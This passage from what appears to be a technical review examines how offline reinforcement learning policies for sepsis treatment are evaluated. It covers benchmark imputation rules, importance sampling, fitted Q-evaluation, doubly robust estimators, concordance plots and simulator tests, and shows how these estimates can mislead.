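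Both proofs use specially constructed problems, and sepsis may be much easier, but they show that good coverage and a suitable model are not enough to guarantee success. One remedy is to assume a stronger condition, Bellman completeness, under which applying the Bellman update to any function the model can represent gives another function it can represent. According to Steier, researchers can rarely check this condition in practice. The other remedy is to stay close to the doctors' policy, but this limits how much the learned policy can improve care.

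### Filling in treatments that doctors rarely gave

To compare these algorithms, researchers can run any policy in a simulated environment such as ICU-Sepsis and count the survivors. But ICU-Sepsis has to produce a next state for all 25 treatments, and in an average state the records support only about three. By default, it gives every other treatment the average effect of the supported ones. Choudhary's team chose this rule so that software expecting every treatment to be available could run, and to avoid inventing harmful or beneficial effects. They regard the unsupported treatments as off limits and warn against using the environment to guide patient care.

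This rule makes reckless policies look safe. Under it, a policy that picks treatments at random achieves 78% survival, the same as the doctors. A method also gains nothing by learning to avoid unsupported treatments, because any policy that uses them has an equivalent that uses only supported ones and scores the same.

*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examined how much the results depend on the rule. Under the software's second option, any unsupported treatment kills the simulated patient. Survival then falls from 78.0% to 0.8% under random treatment, and from 78.2% to 41.6% under the doctors' own policy. The drop for the doctors' policy is so large because nearly half of the simulated patients treated under it receive at least one unsupported treatment.

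The paper proposes reporting a range for each policy. If the transitions for supported treatments are correct, the death rule gives the lowest survival the policy could have. The averaging rule gives the highest, provided that rare treatments have no hidden benefit, meaning that they are no better than the average of the usual ones. Without that assumption, the upper limit is

$$J_{\text{death}}(\pi) + p_{\pi},$$

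where $J_{\text{death}}$ is survival under the death rule and $p_{\pi}$ is the probability that a patient receives at least one unsupported treatment. This is what survival would be if every such treatment were a certain cure.

| Policy | Rare treatments kill | Rare treatments are average | Rare treatments cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using supported treatments only | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
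| BCQ, supported treatments only | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| BCQ, unrestricted | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| IQL, unrestricted | 78.0% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| CQL, unrestricted | 76.2% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
| Doctors | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

One policy reliably beats another only if its lowest possible value is above the other's highest. By this test, the restricted version of BCQ beats the unrestricted versions of IQL and CQL, whatever the rare treatments do. IQL and CQL cannot be ranked against each other because their ranges overlap. No policy is certain to beat the doctors, since their rare choices might have been very good.

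Alif and colleagues then compared 50 policies from 20 learning methods on each of 50 simulated datasets. When at least one policy in a pair used unsupported treatments, only 6.6% of comparisons held without an assumption about those treatments. Assuming that the treatments had no hidden benefit raised the figure to 46.3%, but half of the comparisons that relied on this assumption failed if the treatments had 9% of their largest possible benefit. Most of the comparisons that held were between two policies that used only supported treatments.

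The tutorial on conservative Q-learning bases a medical claim on a benchmark result. It reports 86.0% survival for conservative Q-learning, 84.0% for imitation of the doctors, 82.0% for a standard Q-network and 81.7% for random treatment. From the four-point gap between the two Q-learning methods, it projects about 1,600 lives saved each year in British intensive care. But the exact survival rate for random treatment in this environment is 78.0%, so the tutorial's estimate is 3.7 points too high, an error nearly as large as the gap. The scores also come from simulated patients, whose responses to most treatments are set by the averaging rule.

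The ranges also leave out errors that arise from estimating the supported transitions from limited records. Alif's team measured the effect of these errors in a sepsis simulator whose true transitions are known. With the true transitions, all 152,237 comparisons that passed the test were correct. With transitions estimated from simulated hospital records, about one in ten was wrong. When the team also removed diabetes status from the patient state, 43.7% were wrong.

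## How the value of an untried policy is estimated

Outside a simulator, researchers cannot score a learned policy by running it, so they have to estimate its value from patients whose doctors were not following it. Some off-policy evaluation methods reweight those patients so that, as a group, their care resembles what the policy would have given. Others fit a model that predicts how patients would do under the policy. Luo and colleagues list treatment studies that used each kind of method and several that combined them, so published values for different policies are often not comparable.

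### Reweighting the recorded patients

Importance sampling gives a patient more weight if the policy was more likely than the doctors to choose the treatments that patient received. Suppose doctors give norepinephrine to one in four patients in some state, and the policy would give it to all of them. Each treated patient then stands for four, and the untreated patients count for nothing. Over a whole stay, the method multiplies the ratios from every step. The weight of patient $i$ and the ordinary importance sampling estimate are

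$$w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_{it} \mid s_{it})}{\mu(a_{it} \mid s_{it})}, \qquad \hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i,$$

where $G_i$ is the patient's recorded return. The method needs the returns, the policy's probabilities and the doctors' probabilities. It needs no model of how patients respond to treatment. If the doctors' probabilities are correct and the conditions for learning from records hold, its average over many datasets is the policy's true value. In any one dataset it can be far off, as five invented patients show:

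| Patient | Weight | Return (1 = survived) | Weight × return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | | 8 |

The ordinary estimate is 8/5, or 160% survival. If patient A had died, it would be 40%.

Per-step importance sampling reduces this instability when rewards arrive during the stay. It multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step:

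$$\hat V_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} \left(\prod_{k \le t} \frac{\pi(a_{ik} \mid s_{ik})}{\mu(a_{ik} \mid s_{ik})}\right) r_{it}.$$

A fall in SOFA score at hour four then counts even if the doctor and the policy disagree at hour eight. But if the only reward is for survival, it comes at the last step and is weighted by the full product, so the estimate is the same as the ordinary one.

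Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

For the five patients this gives 8/10, or 80% survival. The result always lies within the range of the recorded returns, which is one reason sepsis studies favour the method. The estimate still depends heavily on patient A, whose death would have lowered it to 20%.

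### How few patients count

Most learned sepsis policies recommend a single treatment in each state. A patient then has a weight above zero only if the doctors followed the recommendation at every step. If doctors follow it 80% of the time, independently at each step, about 1.8% of patients (0.8<sup>18</sup>) will match over 18 four-hour steps, or about 54 out of 3,000. If they follow it half the time, the expected number of matches among 3,000 patients is about 0.01.

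In that second case, no patient matches in about 99 of 100 datasets. The ordinary estimate is then zero, and the weighted one is undefined because its total weight is zero. If one patient matched and survived, that patient's weight would be 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, and the ordinary estimate would be a survival rate of about 8,700%.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* tests a learned policy on 3,855 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis, where returns must lie between −100 and 100. The unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude. On average, only 25 patients had weights above zero. Their stays lasted 3.7 steps, compared with 13 in the whole dataset, because shorter stays include fewer decisions on which the policy and the doctors could differ. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients,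 with an average stay of six steps. The estimates therefore depend on patients who are unlike most people with sepsis.

When some patients have weights but unequal ones, counting them overstates the evidence. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of patients. For the five invented patients it is 10²/(36 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 2.4, although four of them have weights above zero. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective sample size of 2.46 out of 500 for a policy fitted to clinicians' own actions. Small differences in the probability of each treatment multiply over a whole stay, which can leave most of the weight on two or three patients.

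The effective sample size can itself be too high. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) explains that the formula becomes unreliable when very large weights are common enough, because it relies on the variance of the weights. A dataset may by chance lack the rare patients with huge weights, which makes the remaining weights look misleadingly even. The formula also does not use the outcomes, so it gives the same figure whichever of the five patients died.

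Researchers can raise the number by evaluating a less rigid policy. Sun and Tang replaced each single recommendation $a^*$ with a mixture of that treatment and an estimate of the doctors' behaviour:

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}\{a = a^*\} + \varepsilon\, \hat\mu(a \mid s).$$

A disagreement now multiplies a patient's weight by $\varepsilon$ instead of zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 80% agreement, the effective sample size for 3,000 patients rises from 54 to about 109. But the estimate is for a policy that follows the doctors a tenth of the time. Some studies cap large weights instead, which reduces the estimate's variance but biases it, because the capped patients represented many others.

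Marginalised importance sampling avoids the long product. It weights each step by $d^{\pi}(s,a)/d^{\mu}(s,a)$, which is how often the policy would reach a state and give a treatment there, divided by how often the doctors would. A patient whose treatment differed from the policy's yesterday can therefore still contribute to the estimate today. Nobody has observed how often an untried policy reaches each state, so the analyst must estimate the ratio and rely on the state to summarise the patient's history. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a correction for errors in these ratios. The correction has been tested on standard control problems but not yet on patients.

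### The pull towards the doctors' results

Weighted importance sampling gains stability but introduces bias. With one patient, the weights in the numerator and denominator cancel, so the estimate is that patient's return. Because doctors treated the patient, this is on average the value of the doctors' policy, whichever policy the researcher meant to evaluate. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) describes this pattern for a related estimator, whose average moves from the value of the doctors' policy towards that of the evaluated policy as the data grow.

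Suppose doctors prescribe two drugs equally often, and 90% of patients survive on the first and 70% on the second. A policy that gives the first drug to 90% of patients and the second to the rest would achieve 88% survival, compared with 80% for the doctors.

| Number of patients | Average weighted estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% |
| 10 | 87.6% |
| Unlimited | 88.0% |

The bias soon disappears as patients are added if each patient involves only one decision, but with 18 decisions it can persist even with thousands of patients, because so few of them have much weight in the estimate. It makes good policies look worse than they are and bad policies look better. A harmful policy may therefore score about the same as the doctors because there is too little data.

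The selection bias that favoured the zero-drug policy in the AI Clinician study can also distort the score of a policy with one recommendation per state. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, never giving fluid or a vasopressor seemed to beat every other policy because of the same bias. In principle, giving enormous weights to the few very ill patients who went untreated should correct this, but that is impossible if the test data contain no such patients.

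One partial remedy is to compare only stays of equal length. The per-horizon version computes a weighted estimate for each length of stay, then averages the estimates in proportion to how many patients stayed that long. Long stays keep their share of the total if at least one long-stay patient's treatment matches the new policy. But the method keeps the proportions that arose under the doctors' care, and the new policy might change how long patients stay.

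### Estimating what doctors would have done

The weights require the probability of each treatment under the doctors' policy. Hospitals don't record this probability, so analysts have to estimate it, usually with a model that predicts the recorded treatment from the patient's state. Because importance sampling divides by this probability, the model needs to be well calibrated as well as able to predict the most likely treatment. For example, among patients to whom it assigns a 10% chance of norepinephrine, about 10% should have received it.

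Errors in the estimated probabilities multiply along with the ratios. If doctors chose the recorded treatment half the time and the model's estimate is 44%, the ratio is 14% too high at each step, and after 18 steps the weight is ten times what it should be. An error shared by every patient would cancel in the weighted estimate, but errors usually vary between patients. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect in a simulated navigation task with 15 steps and five actions. An average error of 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could shift the policy's estimated value by more than 50%.

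They then compared four models of doctors' behaviour on sepsis data. For each test patient, they took the treatments given to physiologically similar patients as the true probabilities. The table shows the average share of probability that each model placed on the wrong treatments:

| SOFA score | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 25% | 21% | 21% | 13% |
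| 5–9 | 27% | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| 10–13 | 31% | 31% | 40% | 21% |
| 14–23 | 36% | 34% | 43% | 20% |

The nearest-neighbours model estimates the probability of each treatment from the treatments given to the most similar patients in the training data. It had an advantage in this comparison, because the true probabilities also came from similar patients. But it also gave more accurate weighted estimates than the neural network in a separate test against actual returns, so its lead is probably not due only to that advantage. All four models did worse on the sickest patients, whose treatment matters most, than on the least ill, and the neural network was often confident in the wrong treatment.

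A neural network can also assign almost no probability to a treatment that a patient received, which can make the weights unusable even when each patient has few treatment decisions. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied the choice of clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with only two decisions per patient. The effective sample size was about 94 patients, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10<sup>14</sup>. Two ratios can multiply to that number only if the model gave a probability below one in 30 million to a treatment the patient received.

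An estimated probability of treatment can work better than the true one. Suppose doctors decide whether to give a drug by tossing a coin, and by chance 60 of 100 patients receive it, of whom 54 survive. The policy being evaluated would treat everyone. With the true probability of 0.5, the ordinary estimate of survival under that policy is 54/(0.5 × 100), or 108%. With the observed frequency of 0.6, it is 54/(0.6 × 100), or 90%, because using the observed frequency corrects for the chance excess of treated patients.

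*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to sequences of decisions. For ordinary and per-step importance sampling, adding earlier states and treatments to the behaviour model lowers the variance in large samples, even if the doctors ignored that history, but increases the bias in small samples. Sepsis evaluations often rest on the equivalent of a few dozen patients, so the added bias may outweigh the reduction in variance.

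### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids weights by predicting the outcomes. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced it to check whether learned policies met limits on their behaviour, such as keeping a simulated racing car in its lane. It needs the recorded steps and the target policy, but not the doctors' probabilities. The procedure is:

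1. Start with an arbitrary Q-function, $Q_0$.
2. For every recorded step, compute the target $y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_{k-1}(s',a')$.
3. Fit a regression that predicts $y$ from the state and the recorded treatment. The fitted function is $Q_k$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, then average $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_0)\, Q_k(s_0,a)$ over the patients' first states.

If $Q_0$ is zero everywhere and the only reward is for survival at the end of an 18-step stay, the first round includes that reward in the value of the last step. The second round carries it back to the step before, and the 18th round carries it to the first step.

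The corresponding learning algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, takes the maximum over treatments in step 2. Evaluation uses the treatment that the fixed policy would choose, so it does not select the estimate most inflated by chance at every step. But a policy learned from the same records may already favour treatments whose patients happened to do well. Evaluating it on those records counts the same chance outcomes again, so the patients used for evaluation should be separate from those used for learning.

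The main weakness of fitted Q-evaluation is extrapolation error. The regression also assigns values to treatments that no doctor chose, and its output does not distinguish these guesses from values supported by data. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) correctly describes fitted Q-evaluation as more stable than importance sampling when a policy departs from clinicians' behaviour, but this stability can be misleading. When there is little relevant data, importance weights concentrate on a few patients, which shows up as a low effective sample size, whereas a regression can give nearly the same wrong answer every time.

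Confidence intervals do not solve this problem, because refitting the regression on resampled patients shows how much the estimate varies, but a model of the wrong form will be wrong in every sample. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the size of this bias is generally hard to judge from the data. Frost and colleagues could measure the bias in their estimates only because their diabetes patients were simulated.

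### Learned simulators and the trained Q-function

A researcher can also fit a model of how patients respond to treatment and test the policy in it. The researcher estimates the transition probabilities $\hat P(s' \mid s,a)$ and rewards $\hat r(s,a)$ from the records, then solves the Bellman equation for the policy or simulates patients. This works well if every treatment is common in every state, but sepsis data contain few or no examples of many combinations of state and treatment, so the model has to fill them in.

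The resulting values can be impossible. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, survival earned 100 points, death cost 100, the discount factor was 0.95 and the average stay was 13 steps. With mortality of 21%, the doctors' value should be about

$$0.95^{13} \times (0.79 \times 100 - 0.21 \times 100) \approx 30,$$

and this agreed with the estimates from the data. The learned model valued the new policy at about 70. If nobody died and stays remained the same length, the value would be only about 51. To reach 70, the policy would have to save every patient and also cut the average stay to about seven steps. The policy was the best one in that same model, so it had exploited whichever of the model's errors made treatment look most effective.

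The quickest method is to read the value from the Q-function that produced the policy:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_a \hat Q(s_{i0},a).$$

Using the algorithm's own Q-function to value its policy needs no further calculation, but it is a poor test because any error that led the algorithm to choose a treatment also raises that treatment's reported value. Across about 450 training runs on the stroke data, Rhee found that these values were between 5 and 131 times those from fitted Q-evaluation. Fitted Q-evaluation is also only an estimate, but two estimates of the same quantity from the same patients should not differ this much. A conservative algorithm has the opposite problem because its Q-function is designed to understate the value of rare treatments.

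### Doubly robust estimates

A doubly robust estimator starts with a model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct its errors. Jiang and Li extended the idea from single decisions to sequences. The calculation works backwards from the end of each patient's stay:

$$\hat V_t = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\,\hat Q(s_t,a) + \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big[r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

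The first term is the predicted value. The bracket is the difference between what happened after the recorded treatment and what the model predicted. The method therefore needs both a Q-function, often from fitted Q-evaluation, and the doctors' probabilities of choosing each treatment.

Suppose doctors give a drug to 50 of 100 patients at random and 45 of the 50 survive. The policy would treat everyone, so the best estimate of survival is 90% and the correct weight for a treated patient is 2.

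| Model's predicted survival | Weight used | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (wrong) | 2 (correct) | 0.80 + 2 × (45 − 40)/100 = 90% |
| 90% (correct) | 3 (wrong) | 0.90 + 3 × (45 − 45)/100 = 90% |
| 80% (wrong) | 3 (wrong) | 0.80 + 3 × (45 − 40)/100 = 95% |

The estimate can be accurate if either the predicted outcomes or the estimated probabilities of the doctors' treatment choices are accurate. But a state built from hospital records may omit how ill a patient looked, and that omission distorts both.

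The weights still multiply over the stay. A good Q-function makes the corrections smaller, so the estimate varies less than with importance sampling. But Jiang and Li show that even a perfect Q-function leaves the variation due to chance in how patients respond, and the same weights multiply that variation. Thomas and Brunskill divide by the total weight at each step, as in weighted importance sampling, which reduces the variance but adds some bias. They also propose a blended estimate that relies more on the model when the weights are unstable.

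Such combinations can bring back the model's overly optimistic predictions. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* used a weighted doubly robust estimate, and the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors. With weighted per-step importance sampling, which uses no model, the estimates varied more and the apparent advantage disappeared. At least part of the first estimate's greater precision came from a model known to predict impossibly high survival.

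Recent studies often report a doubly robust estimate alongside fitted Q-evaluation. In the sepsis system that Pei and colleagues built, a language model trained on doctors' choices proposes doses and a separate Q-function selects among them. The system's doubly robust value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians' (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300), and its fitted Q-evaluation estimate was also higher. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because the evaluation capped large importance ratios. Capping limits the corrections in a doubly robust estimate, so the estimate depends more on predicted outcomes, as fitted Q-evaluation does.

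### Matched patients and U-shaped plots

Many medical papers add a simpler check called a concordance analysis, which compares outcomes between patients whose care happened to match the learned policy and those whose care did not. If the matched patients did better, researchers take this as a sign that the policy is good.

The analysis resembles importance sampling with the correction removed. For a policy with one recommendation per state, both methods use the patients who matched. Importance sampling gives extra weight to the kinds of patient who seldom match, while a concordance analysis counts everyone equally. The difference is large in the earlier example of 100 mildly ill and 100 severely ill patients, where doctors gave a useful drug mainly to the severely ill. Consider a policy of never giving the drug:

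| Method | Survival for "never treat" |
|---|---|
| Concordance: untreated patients | 85% |
| Concordance: treated patients, for comparison | 63% |
| Importance sampling, with severity in the state | 65% |
| True value | 65% |

The concordance analysis favours withholding the drug by 22 points, although treating everyone would raise survival to 75%.

The U-shaped plot is a graded version of the same comparison. It plots mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. If mortality is lowest where the difference is zero and rises on both sides, the plot seems to show that giving more or less than the recommended dose causes deaths. Plots of this kind supported the AI Clinician and the deep-learning policies that preceded it.

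*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* tests the plot on three policies: a learned sepsis policy, one that chose doses at random, and one that never treated anyone. The learned policy produced the expected U shape for both fluid and vasopressors. The two useless policies also produced U-shaped curves, and for vasopressors all three were indistinguishable.

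For the policy of never treating, the explanation is simple. The recommended dose is always zero, so the difference on the horizontal axis is just the dose the patient received. Sicker patients receive more and die more often, so mortality is lowest at zero. Other policies produce nearly the same curve because of how the doses are grouped. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the middle of every group except the highest lies close to zero on the plot's scale. These invented figures for a vasopressor show the effect:

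| Dose received | Mortality | Difference from "never treat" | Difference from "always give 0.05" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.10 | 20% | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| 0.30 | 30% | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| 1.00 | 50% | +1.00 | +0.95 |

The two policies look the same on an axis that runs to 1.00. Unless a policy recommends the highest dose level, the plot mostly shows how much drug the patient needed. Dose groups that span equal ranges would reduce this problem, but they would leave very few patients in the high-dose groups, and sicker patients would still receive more. The paper advises against using the plots. A researcher who uses one should at least draw the curves for random and zero doses beside it.

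### The 2019 guidelines

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) turned these findings into advice for readers of medical studies in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*. They suggest that readers ask whether the algorithm had every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions. The calculation cannot reveal that such a variable is missing, so researchers have to ask clinicians what they take into account.

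The guidelines also call for reporting the effective sample size, a measure of how large the data really were. This number is larger when a policy stays close to what doctors do, so Gottesman and colleagues expect the method to be more reliable for refining current practice than for discovering new treatments. Three of the AI Clinician's authors signed these guidelines, but the reply to Jeter's group two months later did not report the effective sample size.

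Finally, readers should ask whether the policy would behave as intended with new patients. A reward based on blood pressure alone could encourage harmful vasopressor doses, and a policy that suits one hospital may fail in another, or in the same hospital a year later. The group's 2018 experiments show why someone has to inspect the actual recommendations. One algorithm recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors used it, because ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The excess disappeared when the team added fluids and vasopressors to the options. In another experiment, the team grouped the same patients into 100 states five times, changing only the random starting point. The policies learned from the last four groupings agreed with the first policy on just 26% of treatments.

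## Tests of whether the estimates can be trusted

Researchers cannot check an estimated value directly against hospital records, so they test the estimators in other ways. Some use simulated patients, for whom they can calculate a policy's true value. Others score obviously bad policies (such as choosing doses at random), retrain a policy with slightly different settings, or move it to another hospital.

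### Ranking policies in a sepsis simulator

A research team usually trains many versions of a policy and keeps the one with the highest estimated value. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) tested which estimators pick a good policy. Its simulated sepsis patients are described by diabetes status, heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and glucose. At each step, a policy can switch antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation each on or off, which gives eight combinations. The score is 1 if the patient recovers and −1 if the patient dies.

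Tang and Wiens simulated 10,000 patients for training and another 10,000 for evaluation, all treated at random. They trained 96 policies on the first group, varying the size of the neural network, the learning rate and the number of training rounds. They then estimated each policy's value from the second group, ranked the policies by these estimates, and compared that ranking with the true one. They ran the experiment ten times. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

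| Source of the estimate | Rank correlation with true values |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Learned model of patients | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using fitted Q-evaluation | 0.64 |
| The Q-values from training | below 0.3 |

The clearest result, in the last row, is that a policy's own Q-values are almost no help in judging whether it is better than another policy, so studies that report them as evidence of benefit have not evaluated the policy. The doubly robust estimate also ranked policies less accurately than either of the two methods it combines. It sometimes picked a policy more than 0.5 below the best candidate, which is equivalent to about 25 extra deaths per hundred patients.

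All the methods usually ranked a near-best policy among their top five. A researcher with a simulator can run all five and keep the best, but a team with only hospital records has to choose one without seeing how any of them performs.

An estimator can also rank policies well without estimating their values accurately. The learned model scored nearly every policy close to 0, whatever its true value, but still put them in a reasonable order. Weighted importance sampling scattered its scores across almost the whole range from −1 to 1, probably because so few patients matched any given policy. With eight treatments chosen at random, the chance of matching a policy for four steps in a row is 1 in 4,096, or two or three patients in 10,000. An estimator that only ranks well can help a team choose between its own policies, but it cannot show that the chosen policy is better than the doctors' decisions.

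The ranking task may also have been fairly easy. Some of the 96 policies had only one round of training, in which an algorithm learns about outcomes one step away, and others had 32. Telling a barely trained policy from a fully trained one is easier than choosing between two good ones.

### Predicting performance in simulated trials

*EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) describes a harder test. Each simulated patient has a disease that moves between hidden states, and a policy is given only the symptoms, which overlap between states. There are 16 treatments, and one that works in one state may fail in another. Treatment ends when the patient goes into remission or time runs out. Extreme symptoms count as adverse events. The software can generate any number of such diseases, and the study used eight.

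For each disease, the team simulated a trial of 131,072 patients, about seven times the number of intensive care stays in Sun and Tang's sepsis cohort. It assigned treatments at random, with higher probabilities for those with better average results. The team trained several offline algorithms on the trial data and estimated the value of each policy with five common methods: ordinary and weighted importance sampling, the per-step version of each, and a direct model of outcomes. It then ran the policies on 1,000 new patients to see how they performed.

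Hargrave and colleagues concluded that these estimators could not be trusted to predict how well a policy would do. The failure is serious because the test conditions were better than in any hospital. The trial assigned treatments at random, so no hidden judgement about a patient's condition affected the choice, and there was plenty of data.

The learning results were more encouraging. Conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning and an ordinary deep Q-network all beat the simulated standard of care, and conservative Q-learning did best. But that standard is a weak comparison, because it is a fixed rule based on each treatment's average effect, with an exception to avoid treatments that would worsen a severe symptom. It does not infer the patient's disease state, which a real doctor would try to do. The advantage over it also did not extend to the smaller datasets typical in healthcare.

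A raw score from this benchmark is hard to interpret without a baseline for the same disease. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that choosing treatments at random earns an average reward between −19.36 and 7.40, depending on which of the eight diseases is being treated. A learned policy that scored 5 would be far better than random in the disease with the lowest baseline, but worse than random in the disease with the highest.

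### What the simulators leave out

In Tang and Wiens's simulator, every measurement is exact and none is missing. They list this as a limitation, along with the small set of treatments, the short courses and the single reward at the end. They also tried evaluation data from a near-optimal policy that explored less, and the choice of policy became slightly worse. But they had trained the 96 policies on patients treated at random, so every treatment was common in the training data. In real records, many treatments are rare, as ICU-Sepsis showed.

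The simulator also gives the estimator everything that affects the outcome. When Alif and colleagues left diabetes status out of a simulated patient's state, their policy comparisons became much less reliable. EpiCare hides the disease state, but its trial randomises treatment, so the hidden state can't influence which treatment a patient gets. In hospital care, factors missing from the record affect both the outcome and the doctor's choice of treatment.

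EpiCare's diseases are also invented. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025), which uses the benchmark, explains that each treatment scales the probabilities of moving from one disease state to another. EpiCare does not model dose adjustments or the build-up of fluid over several days. The paper states that the benchmark does not replace clinical validation.

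If an estimator fails on a simulated trial with more than 100,000 patients, there is little reason to expect it to work on a few thousand hospital records. But an estimator that succeeds may still fail in a hospital because of something the simulator left out.

### When random treatment beats the doctors

Researchers can also test an estimator on real records by having it evaluate a policy that nobody would want. Using MIMIC-III sepsis patients, Luo and colleagues compared four learned policies with five crude rules, such as giving everyone the lowest or highest dose level, and with a neural network that imitated doctors. They evaluated each of the ten policies using nine measures, three rewards, 13 groups of patients and five random starts, for a total of 17,550 evaluations.

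The table shows results for the simplest reward, 100 for survival and −100 for death. The doctors' actual average return was 61.54.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among 25 treatments | 86.80 | −0.58 |
| Random choice, in proportion to doctors' overall use | 86.87 | −0.49 |
| Lowest dose level of both drugs for everyone | 84.29 | −0.95 |
| Highest dose level of both drugs for everyone | −89.05 | −0.38 |
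| Imitation of doctors | 86.66 | −0.54 |
| Deep Q-network | 87.62 | −0.35 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 89.37 | −0.51 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 84.29 | −0.54 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 84.29 | −0.95 |

Weighted importance sampling gives choosing doses at random a value of 86.80, about 25 points above the doctors' 61.54. Conservative Q-learning's 89.37 is only about 2.6 points higher than the random policy's value, but a paper that left out the random policy would seem to have found a large improvement on the doctors. The doubly robust estimates are no more believable. They are near zero for every policy, and they are higher for giving everyone the highest dose of both drugs than for imitating the doctors.

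The weighted estimates appear to depend on very few patients. With the same discount factor as the AI Clinician, 0.99, a survivor with a full 18-step record earns 84.29 points, exactly the score of three policies in the table. A survivor with 15 steps earns 100 × 0.99<sup>14</sup> = 86.87, the score of the second random policy. That policy gives some probability to every treatment, so every patient in the test set has some weight, including those who died. An average over all of them would hardly ever equal one survivor's return to two decimal places unless nearly all the weight was on that patient, or on a few with the same outcome and length of stay.

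Results for smaller groups of patients support the same conclusion. Luo and colleagues grouped patients by the change in their National Early Warning Score 2, a bedside score for how likely a patient is to deteriorate. In two neighbouring groups, both improving at a moderate rate, the doctors' average returns were 67.49 and 68.67, but the estimated value of random treatment was −94.09 in the first and 88.63 in the second. No real difference between the groups could explain that gap. The heavily weighted patients had probably died in the first group and survived in the second.

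The ranking of the policies depended on the reward. With a reward based on SOFA scores and lactate, both random policies had higher weighted estimates than all four learned policies. With a reward based on the early warning score, the deep Q-network had the best weighted estimate among the learned policies, although it agreed with doctors much less often than the others. Its agreement score was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for the imitation network.

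Luo and colleagues recalibrated their model of the doctors' behaviour by a standard method, but this did not fix the estimates. Errors in small probabilities produce very large weights, so a better model could have helped, but the recalibrated one gave more probabilities close to 0 and 1. The largest weights grew larger, and random treatment still scored 86.0.

The study is better evidence against the estimates than against the learning algorithms. Each algorithm used only a single linear layer, so a larger network might have learned a better policy. The team also weakened the doubly robust estimates by fitting their Q-function to the doctors' later decisions instead of those of the policy being evaluated. But neither limitation explains why weighted importance sampling rated random doses above the doctors' care. Many sepsis studies have used that estimator, and adding a random baseline to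 such a study takes almost no extra work.

### Similar values, different doses

An estimate can also fail by giving the same value to policies that would treat patients very differently. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, used data from 7,956 MIMIC-III patients to retrain the kind of deep Q-network that Raghu and colleagues had used for sepsis, changing one reasonable design choice at a time. The starting version had one-hour time steps, a summary of each patient's full history including past treatment, and a reward for lowering the predicted risk of death within 30 days.

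| Change | Effect on the recommendations |
|---|---|
| Leave past treatment out of the state | A vasopressor at every time point; average doses 1.6 to 1.8 times as high for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 times for fluid |
| Four-hour steps instead of one-hour | Vasopressors 40% more often; fluid alone 34% less often |
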